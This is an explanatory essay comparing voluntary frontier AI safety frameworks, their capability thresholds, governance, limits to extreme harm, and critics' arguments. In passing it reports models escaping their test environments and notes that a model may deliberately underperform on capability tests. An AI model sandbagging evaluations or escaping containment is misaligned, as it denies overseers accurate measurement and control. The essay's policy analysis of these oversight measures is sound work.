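# Do voluntary AI safety frameworks constrain developers, and do they tolerate harms short of mass casualties?

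## What developer safety frameworks are and what they promise

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit extreme risks from its models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The frameworks cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Most deal with harm on the largest scale, such as an epidemic started with an engineered pathogen. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Twelve developers had published one by December 2025, according to that month's edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

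No law required the first frameworks, and each developer still writes, interprets and revises its own. Critics argue that rules a company can rewrite will not constrain it once they become expensive to follow. They also argue that rules written for mass casualties do not address smaller but still serious harms, including deaths. These objections matter outside the companies too, because California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all build on such frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research institute.

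### The if-then structure

Most frameworks rest on an if-then commitment. If a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, known as a capability threshold, the developer will put stated safeguards in place or withhold the model. This suits developers who do not know when a dangerous ability will arrive. They can easily agree to it while models are weak, and it is meant to settle the response before a finished product and a launch date can influence the decision.

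Developers use dangerous-capability tests to check whether a model has reached the threshold. Testers may ask the model hard biology questions and compare its answers with experts' answers. They may also run uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. If a model fails on the first try but would succeed by the tenth, testers who try only once will underestimate what a patient attacker could do with it.

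Some safeguards limit what users can get out of a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering requests and answers, and checking who may use it. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, so security against theft counts as a safety measure.

Not every framework has all of these parts. Of the twelve that METR compared, nine contain capability thresholds, and those from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not. Nine state conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight for halting its development. Frameworks therefore vary considerably in strength, and a company can have one without having promised to halt deployment or development.

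### Where the frameworks came from

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have internal and external testers attack their models to find flaws before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, help people recognise AI-generated content, and publish what their models can and cannot do. The commitments covered many kinds of harm, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as well as biological and cyber risks. But they set no thresholds and named no test result that would require a company to withhold a model.

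The frameworks set a much more precise trigger than anything in the White House text, but covered a much narrower range of harm. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic was the first to try it, that September. According to GovAI, Anthropic's policy defined levels of capability and paired them with required protections called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026.

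OpenAI followed on December 18, 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI would grade each as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards. The March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces the rule that OpenAI could deploy a model only if its grade after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that grade was high or lower.

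At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, to set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how they would stay below them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep its risks below the thresholds. Each agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. What had begun as one company's experiment became a common format, though each signatory could set its own thresholds.

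### One biological threshold, step by step

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two weapons thresholds, the lower of which concerns weapons that already exist in some form. A model reaches this threshold when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

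Developers first test their models. According to METR, Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, tested how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology problems. Such tests need a point of comparison, since a determined novice can learn a good deal without AI. An earlier wording of Anthropic's threshold, which METR quotes, compared an attacker who has the full model with one who has the online resources of 2023. Both have money and up to a year, and neither starts with specialist knowledge. OpenAI's comparison is with the tools of 2021. Fixing the year stops the threshold from rising as each new model makes the last one's help seem ordinary. Meta's wording is weaker on this point. Its test is how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" an attack, which, read literally,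 could exclude help that an attacker might find elsewhere.

Next the company has to turn test scores into a finding, and there is no pass mark. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on fixed tests and committed instead to making an affirmative case that a model was still far enough from the threshold. It argued that tests chosen in advance might miss new dangers or prove too cautious. This approach is sensible because doubt counts against the model, but it makes the finding a judgement. Anthropic first switched on the safeguards for this threshold in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, when it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to a different risk in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), announcing that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in a coming model, Astra. In February, Anthropic (2026) conceded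 on its policy web page that ruling out that a model had reached a threshold for automated AI research had become increasingly difficult and took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Models at the biological threshold require the safeguards that Anthropic calls ASL-3. These include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Vetted users with a legitimate need can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request to get past the safeguards, and it maintains security controls on the weights. Under the industry-wide standard in the same policy, a developer should be able to present an argument showing that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights. Anthropic expects to meet that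 standard continuously but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

Anthropic's own staff make most decisions under its safety policy. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant development and deployment decisions and interprets the policy. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report that sets out the dangers of its models and argues that the models' benefits justify those dangers. The chief executive and the officer make the final decision on whether that assessment is adequate and on the plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in Anthropic's governance. The company needs approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other developers' models would pose much of the danger anyway. Outside reviewers may publish criticism,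 but they have no veto.

Frameworks differ most on whether to release a model or hold it back. OpenAI explicitly commits not to deploy a model that reaches its "high" level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and at the "critical" level it also requires safeguards during development. However, OpenAI itself decides what counts as sufficient. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are now. But it makes definite promises to delay only for models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, and only in certain competitive situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead. For a model that crosses only the biological threshold, Anthropic promises protections but does not expressly promise to hold the model back if they fail. It says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

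### The frameworks in force and the harm they count

Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on December 2, 2026, and still lists version 3.4, in effect since July 8, as current. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) published a second document in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, and in it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The table gives the versions for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that METR listed in December 2025.

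| Developer and framework | Version and date | Risks covered | Harm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | "Catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, such as existential threats or fundamental destabilisation of global systems |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2, April 15, 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars |
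| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0, September 2025 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment | "Severe harm", which it ties to described capability levels |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | 1.1, February 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | A "catastrophic outcome", which it ties to listed threat scenarios |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | August 2025 | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | In the draft of February 2025: large-scale violence, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction |

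Only one of these entries, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets a numerical threshold. Under its definition, an attack that killed 300 people and did $10 billion of damage would not be a severe harm. Anthropic's phrase is vaguer and, if anything, sets a higher bar. The one concrete marker in its policy is the threshold for novel weapons, which covers events with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. The company keeps this meaning separate from the numerical definitions in statutes such as SB 53, which it addresses in other documents.

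A harm threshold sets how bad an outcome must be, but a full statement of risk tolerance would also set how likely that outcome may become before the developer has to act. The frameworks mostly refer to keeping risk at an "acceptable" level, and METR noted in March 2025 that there was no consensus on what that level is.

The threshold also determines which risks a framework covers. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in 2025. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes the company's explanation that such risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, and finds it unconvincing. A related risk has since reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for regulators, whose contents include a tier for "harmful manipulation".

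Developers also have some rules for smaller harms. Anthropic points to its Usage Policy and its research on social impacts for other concerns, and OpenAI treats its framework as one part of a wider set of safety measures. Some frameworks also cover harms short of catastrophe. According to METR, Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA's covers unlawful discrimination at scale. The largest developers' frameworks, however, reserve if-then commitments, with their tests before release and conditions for stopping, for extreme harm.

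### Text, compliance and effect

People who argue over whether frameworks "work" are often asking different questions. They may be asking what a company's framework says, whether the company followed it, or whether the company would have acted differently without it. An answer to one question is poor evidence about the others.

A framework's text is the easiest part to check, since anyone can compare versions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The 2026 version makes a weaker promise, because the company writes that it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The two documents don't show whether Anthropic behaved less carefully afterwards.

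Checking whether a developer has complied with its framework takes inside knowledge. In October 2024 Anthropic published a review of its first year under its policy and listed four places where it had missed the letter of that policy. In the most recent round of tests, the testers finished three days late and replaced the autonomy tasks that the policy named. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best. Tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged the danger minimal in every case, and the lapses do look small. But the company also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and loosened the requirement on margins, so that similar conduct would comply in future. There may have been good reasons for both changes (rushed tests are worse, for example), but a record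 of compliance means less when the company being judged can also change the requirements.

Outsiders now have somewhat better ways to check. Anthropic commissions a third-party review about once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed its procedures. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Evaluators with such access can see whether a safeguard exists and how well it works, which readers of the published policy have to take on trust.

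Effect is the hardest of the three to establish, because it depends on what a company would have done without a framework. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had put off releasing new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the delay would last six weeks, and longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. This is a real and costly restraint, and it looks like what a framework should produce, but the article does not connect it with any threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Hacking was among the dangers in question, and version 3.4 of the policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. The delay also followed a summer in which models from several companies had escaped their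 test environments, and Amodei hoped to nudge competitors towards a wider halt. Anthropic might have delayed the release for these reasons even without a framework.

A framework can lead a company to hire the people and build the classifiers that a later threshold will require, long before any release decision. Anthropic counts this "forcing function" among its policy's past successes. If that is right, counting delayed releases would miss some of the framework's effect, because the safeguards would be ready when the model was.

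## The case for voluntary frameworks limited to extreme harm

Besides early preparation, defenders of the frameworks argue that a company with written thresholds, a set decision process and a published framework will act more carefully than it otherwise would, and that its rivals will feel pressure to follow. Few of them deny that a company can go back on its own rules. Some of these defenders work outside the industry. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, for example, policy analysts assessed Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks against their own criteria and concluded that such policies do more good than harm.

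### How a framework could constrain a company

Setting a threshold before the pressure of a launch narrows later disputes. Without one, an employee who thinks a model is dangerous has to argue both about how much danger is acceptable and about whether the model exceeds it. If the company has already written down a threshold, the employee only has to argue about whether the model exceeds it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, warns in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc without thresholds set in advance.

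Companies can adopt an if-then commitment without agreeing on whether major risks are imminent, as the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out. A sceptic who doubts that any model will ever help a novice make a pathogen loses nothing by promising what to do if one does. Signing therefore doesn't show that a company will be willing to make sacrifices once the condition is met.

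OpenAI's Astra model shows how a threshold set in advance can take effect. In April 2025 the company wrote that if a model reached "critical" hacking ability, it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet that level. More than sixteen months later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level and required stronger safeguards. Anyone at OpenAI who wanted those safeguards could cite a rule that predated the product. But the company could still change the rule. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra came close to the threshold.

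Defenders also value knowing who decides. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. The group has no veto, since the company's leadership appoints its members and can act without it. But OpenAI promises to record the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, and they can report suspected violations. An executive who overrules the group therefore does so knowing that colleagues can find out what it advised.

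Publishing a framework extends this pressure beyond the company. Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, argues that a company that backslides on a public promise risks public outrage and government action. A commenter on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, who has studied voluntary commitments in other industries, adds that breaking a promise makes a company look untrustworthy to its own employees and may expose it to claims of deceptive advertising. These risks are real, but they arise only if somebody notices the breach. Wildeford concedes that the system depends on governments and the public paying attention.

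### The Race to the Top

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a theory of how one company's good practice could spread to the rest of the industry, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes this as showing that a responsible practice is possible and then using market-like forces to make other companies adopt it. He stresses that it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

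The process starts when Anthropic adopts such a practice, which Amodei calls X. Anthropic becomes known for X and attracts job applicants who care about it. Amodei says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of such a practice. When one of these candidates accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few candidates have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

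Amodei adds that other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and that detailed public analyses of risk can improve society's oversight of the whole industry. Amodei compares the overall effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate the effect because it works implicitly and without central direction.

The recruitment channel requires no goodwill from rivals, because a company that keeps losing researchers because it lacks a practice has a selfish reason to copy it. But candidates can reward only what they can see, so a rival might copy the visible part and skip the rest. The channel also depends on companies needing recruits. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies. If these companies come to need fewer people, a candidate's refusal to join will matter less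 to them.

Amodei acknowledges that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, but that a company that stays in the lead also speeds up the field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he also accepts that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. He responds that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that its pause in new releases in November is a recent example.

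OpenAI's framework is better evidence that rivals copy each other than Amodei's account of recruitment. Amodei names no rival or particular practice, and his account flatters the company he runs. In its framework's footnotes, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for choosing risks. This suggests that ideas spread between competitors, and not only from the leader, although a report format is easy to copy.

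Embedded evaluators, such as the METR team at Anthropic, are a more demanding test. Anthropic committed to them unilaterally in autumn 2026. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The order of events fits Amodei's theory, but government pressure could explain OpenAI's decision equally well, because the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary industry commitments, had meanwhile advocated similar steps.

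Competition can also lower standards, and OpenAI's framework allows this within limits. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. A defender can fairly say that these conditions limit how far competition can weaken OpenAI's safeguards, although the minimum they set falls whenever the rival's standards do.

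### From voluntary practice to law

Many defenders see voluntary frameworks as a step toward regulation. Wildeford, writing during the Paris summit of February 2025, describes a typical sequence. Companies first write internal policies, then agree with governments on broad goals, as they did at the White House and in Seoul. Practices that prove workable become industry best practice. If too few companies follow them, or they are inadequate, legislators can make them binding and add requirements. Wildeford cites the precedent of aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations before federal regulators built formal rules on them.

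The argument for trying voluntary frameworks before legislating is that rules written in advance can go badly wrong. Wildeford's example is the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law that requires environmental reviews of major projects. Full reviews have sometimes taken more than four or five years, and they have delayed clean energy projects that would have helped the environment. If several companies have already tried a practice, legislators have some evidence that a rule based on it will work.

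Voluntary practice can also gain legal force without a new statute. When courts decide whether a company was negligent, they often look at what similar companies do. A precaution that experts endorse and many developers take can therefore become part of the standard of reasonable care, even if some developers don't take it. On this view, a developer that never wrote a framework could still lose a lawsuit for lacking safeguards that its competitors had.

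Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, argues that legislators should not fix technical standards while the technology is changing this fast. For example, rules often single out models by the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to measure and has tended to rise with ability. But the Frontier Model Forum notes that better algorithms have made it possible to build high-risk systems with less computation than experts once thought necessary. A fixed threshold can miss small dangerous models and overwhelm evaluators with large harmless ones. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on past failures, but no comparable data exist for frontier AI.

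Definitions pose a similar problem. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Ben Lorica (2026) considers proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces better AI systems. He asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. He is not sure what a ban would prohibit without a clear definition.

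These are good reasons to keep technical details out of statutes, but much weaker reasons to have no statute, because a law can require developers to publish a framework and follow it while leaving the thresholds to them. Legislators have begun to take this approach. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing its law to influence AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. When the White House commitments appeared in 2023, GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* left open whether they would help or hinder regulation. The three state laws are evidence that they helped. Companies may also keep voluntary rules alongside the legal ones, as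 OpenAI plans to do where its own practices exceed legal requirements.

The speed of AI development, however, weakens this part of the case. If AI changes too quickly for legislators to write good standards, it may also change too quickly for company policy to develop gradually into law. Aviation had decades to make that transition. Wildeford accepts this and thinks governments may have to step in earlier than they normally would. He also thinks voluntary commitments probably need to become binding, because a company that ignores safety can gain an advantage over those that don't. Amodei has also moved toward binding rules. In November 2026 he proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of self-improvement, and the overall pace of frontier development. The strongest version of the defence therefore treats voluntary frameworks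 as a first step toward law.

### Why defenders keep the scope narrow

OpenAI has published the most explicit rule for deciding which risks belong in a framework. It tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets all five criteria. The table applies these criteria to the risk of a model helping novices make biological weapons, which OpenAI tracks, and to persuasion, which it stopped tracking in 2025. OpenAI has not published how it judged these risks on each criterion, so most of the entries are interpretations based on its definitions.

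| Criterion | What it requires | Biological weapons | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Passes: a model could guide a novice through laboratory work | Unclear: models can write propaganda, but the path to mass death or vast economic loss is long |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Passes: OpenAI tests knowledge of five stages, from the first idea to release | Unclear: a test can detect changed opinions more easily than what follows from them |
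| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Passes: an epidemic could do this | Fails: OpenAI points to its definition of severe harm in excluding persuasion |
| Net new | An outcome that existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker | Passes if novices could not have made the weapon before | Unclear: propaganda is old, but AI makes it cheaper |
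| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Passes: nobody can recall a contagious pathogen | Probably fails: the effects build up slowly, and others can respond |

Because a risk must meet every criterion to be tracked, a company can exclude even a very serious one. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked risks to a list of risks it researches without the same thresholds. It explained that outsiders cannot fully study nuclear weapons development because much of the necessary information is classified. Whether a company tracks a risk therefore depends on whether it can test for it as well as on how bad the outcome would be.

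The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives similar reasons on behalf of the industry. The forum considers frameworks most useful where AI adds substantially to an existing danger, the harm would be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it (even if it is unlikely), and it could be sudden or irreversible. Because such risks may give little warning, the forum thinks they justify unusual measures such as holding back a model or stopping its development.

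The forum also has practical reasons for leaving other risks out. Sorting risks by severity lets a company focus on the most severe ones. Governments broadly agree on the dangers of weapons of mass destruction, but culture may shape how people see other harms from AI. A company can hardly apply one threshold worldwide if countries disagree about what counts as harm. The forum adds that many frameworks use methods from safety and security engineering, and that these methods suit risks that people widely agree on.

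A company could accept all of the forum's reasons and still choose a lower threshold than OpenAI's. The forum describes large-scale economic damage as tens of billions of dollars, and notes that Britain's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. OpenAI's figure for deaths is in the same range, but its figure for economic damage is roughly ten times higher.

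A narrow framework is responsible only if the harms it leaves out are handled elsewhere, and defenders say they are. OpenAI leaves lesser harms to its wider safety measures and says it sets a high bar so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June also gives youth safety and deepfakes their own headings, separate from frontier safety.

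Existing law also applies to AI. Lorica, who rates the chance of an AI catastrophe as low, would rather govern AI through existing laws for particular industries. Wildeford gives the example of a political consultant who used AI to imitate President Biden's voice in calls discouraging people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. The Federal Communications Commission relied on a 1991 law against unsolicited recorded calls. The consultant was fined $6 million, and the company that carried the calls was fined $1 million. This example supports the claim that AI does not put people beyond the law. But the penalties came after the calls had gone out, and Wildeford admits that enforcing the law and containing the damage are separate problems.

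Defenders treat catastrophe separately mainly because it has to be prevented, whereas lesser harms can be corrected afterwards. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, its developer can retrain it, a court can award compensation and a legislature can write a rule. Wildeford cites the Austin Dam in Pennsylvania, which collapsed in 1911, killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. If a disaster killed everyone on Earth, nobody would be left to learn from it, so precautions against any failure that could do this have to be in place beforehand.

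This argument strongly supports strict precautions against irreversible catastrophe, but it is much weaker support for tolerating smaller disasters. The 78 deaths at Austin fall far below OpenAI's harm threshold, and the law that followed could not help the people who died. Anyone defending a framework limited to extreme harm has to show that adding lesser harms would weaken its protection against the greater ones, or that other rules already prevent the lesser harms well enough.

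### The facts on which the case depends

The case for having frameworks and the case for limiting them to extreme harm can fail separately. The first four premises concern whether frameworks constrain developers, and the last two concern which harms the frameworks should cover.

1. Developers keep to a threshold when doing so is expensive. A pattern of companies loosening or reinterpreting thresholds as their models approach them would refute this, however many cheap promises they had kept.
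2. Employees or outsiders can detect a breach, and a breach costs the company something. If a developer dropped a central promise and kept its staff, customers and standing with governments, the reputational argument would look weak.
3. Rivals copy costly practices without a government telling them to. The best evidence would be a practice that spread before officials asked for it. If only report formats and other cheap practices spread in this way, the Race to the Top is real but not worth much.
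4. Voluntary practice helps to produce laws that bind. This would be false if companies successfully used their frameworks as an argument against legislation, or if the resulting laws left them as free to change their promises as before.
5. Usage policies, product teams and existing law deal adequately with serious harms below the threshold. The harms of 2025 and 2026 allow a direct test: whether anyone responded, how quickly, and how many people had already suffered by then.
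6. A broader framework would give worse protection against catastrophe. If a developer can apply tests and release conditions to smaller harms while its work on biological weapons stays as good as before, the need to concentrate effort is no reason to leave those harms out.

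## The case that companies cannot bind themselves with rules they can rewrite

Critics of the frameworks doubt above all that a developer will keep to a threshold once doing so becomes expensive. A contract binds a company because the other party can refuse to waive its terms, but a safety framework has no other party. The company writes the threshold, its staff choose the tests and how much effort to put into eliciting the model's capabilities, and its executives interpret ambiguous results. The company then judges its own compliance, and it can rewrite the rule if it dislikes the answer. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, objects that the party with the most to gain from a release both defines what is safe enough and decides whether the model meets that standard.

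There are innocent reasons for this arrangement. Nobody outside the company knows the model as well, and developers learn more about the risks as they go, which METR gives as a reason for revising the frameworks. If nobody could amend the rules, companies would still have to run the tests of 2023. But a team under pressure to ship can make small, lenient choices that add up, such as picking a slightly easier test, reading a borderline score generously or interpreting a loosely worded rule narrowly. Each choice may be defensible. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, has described this kind of pressure inside the company.

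Amending its rules gives a company more freedom than any of these choices. If the company runs a test that departs from its rule, an outsider may later compare the two and find the discrepancy, which the company can avoid by changing the rule instead.

### Investors and suppliers

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made the argument on economic grounds in July 2024. In a passage that Gallagher quotes, they wrote that responsible scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that training a frontier model takes so much computing power that only the largest technology companies and a few big investors can pay for it, and these backers want a return. If a backer thought a developer might withhold a model that had cost billions because of safety concerns, it could fund a less cautious developer or build its own models. For a listed company, they added,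 continuing to pay might even breach its duty to shareholders. A developer that starts out caring mainly about safety therefore has to act as if it cared mainly about profit, or lose the computing power it needs to stay at the frontier.

Hermle and Leicht's main example is the attempt by OpenAI's board to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and had no seat on the board, came close within hours to taking away most of the company's computing power and staff, and OpenAI rehired Altman. The episode is good evidence that a supplier can defeat a board, although the dispute was not about a safety threshold. Hermle and Leicht also pointed out that Meta had published no framework and had suffered nothing for it. That evidence is weaker now, because Meta published one in February 2025, when the deadline set at Seoul arrived. International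 pressure could evidently get a company to publish a framework, but publishing one demands much less of a company than delaying a model.

Hermle and Leicht accept that profit and safety often coincide, since customers want reliable products, but they expect the two to diverge when being first is worth a great deal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Hermle and Leicht's theory predicts that a company in that position will drop its most expensive promises, and in February 2026 Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause. Its delay of new models in November fits the theory less well, though a company also has a commercial reason to protect its model weights from theft.

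### Confidence without numbers

A promise to keep risk "acceptable" constrains a company very little until someone specifies how much risk is acceptable. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer make this criticism of five frameworks published up to March 2025. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, but speak only for themselves. They think a developer should estimate its chances of overlooking a dangerous ability, or of testing for one and missing it, and how much risk would remain after every safeguard. None of the five frameworks sets out a process for making these estimates.

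The gap matters most in testing. A model may fail a test because of poor elicitation or because it underperformed on purpose, so the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Collman and colleagues find that several frameworks still treat it as a measurement of the model's full ability. They show this by adding words to the companies' own sentences, such as "we believe" to Anthropic's statement that its basic safeguards were appropriate for its current models. A company that states its beliefs as facts has less reason to plan for being wrong.

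Persuasion is another of their examples. Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. But it also promised to make a compelling case that it had not left out any substantial threat, and a lack of understanding about persuasion cannot support that case.

Collman and colleagues suspect that incentives explain the omissions, because an honest estimate of the total risk might discourage investors and lead politicians to ask whether these companies should exist. They expect that estimate to be high because they believe that anyone who built superintelligence with today's understanding would most likely cause a disaster. But they admit that they can only guess how far the omissions reflect motivated reasoning rather than honest error.

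Developers have a reasonable argument for leaving numbers out, because they lack the failure data that aviation regulators have and an invented figure could give false comfort. Collman and colleagues answer that even a guess is worth publishing, because others can criticise it and the company can update it. They seem right if the purpose is to hold a company to its word. If a developer had written that it would accept a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year, outsiders could argue that a given model exceeded it. Anthropic's newer Risk Reports partly address the criticism.

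They also noticed that Anthropic's original policy promised to manage the company's plans and finances so that it could support a pause, and that no other framework had anything similar. By March 2025 Anthropic had removed that promise, though it still promised to pause if necessary. A pause will cost a company more if it has not prepared for one.

### Two companies and a promise

An example with invented numbers shows when such a promise holds. Two companies have each promised not to ship a model until they have adequate safeguards. Both have a model ready, but the safeguards are late. A company that waits while its rival ships loses 10 in customers and investors. If both wait, each loses only 2 from delayed sales. A company that ships breaks its promise and loses 4 in trust, whatever its rival does.

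| | B waits | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A loses 2, B loses 2 | A loses 10, B loses 4 |
| **A ships** | A loses 4, B loses 10 | A loses 4, B loses 4 |

If both companies are waiting, one that switched to shipping would lose 4 instead of 2, so neither wants to switch. If both are shipping, one that switched to waiting would lose 10 instead of 4, so neither wants to switch then either. Both outcomes are stable, although both companies would prefer the one in which they wait.

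The outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will wait with probability *p*, A's expected loss from waiting is 2*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 − 8*p*. That is less than 4 only if *p* is above 75%. With more rivals, A must be more confident that each will wait. If A had four rivals, each deciding independently, and any one of them could impose the full loss of 10 by shipping, A would have to be about 93% sure that each would wait.

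Developers often say that they have to race because others will, and that they at least race more safely. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, replies that this reasoning gives a company an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances. The example supports this reply, because shipping is the better choice for each company only because it expects the other to ship, and a company that ships for this reason gives the other the same reason to ship.

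The size of the penalty matters too. With a penalty above 10, waiting would be the better choice whatever the rival did. With a penalty below 2, shipping would always be better, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the developers' position this way. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking an agreement even if the other keeps it, so the agreement needs enforcement. With a penalty of 4, two companies that trust each other have no reason to cheat.

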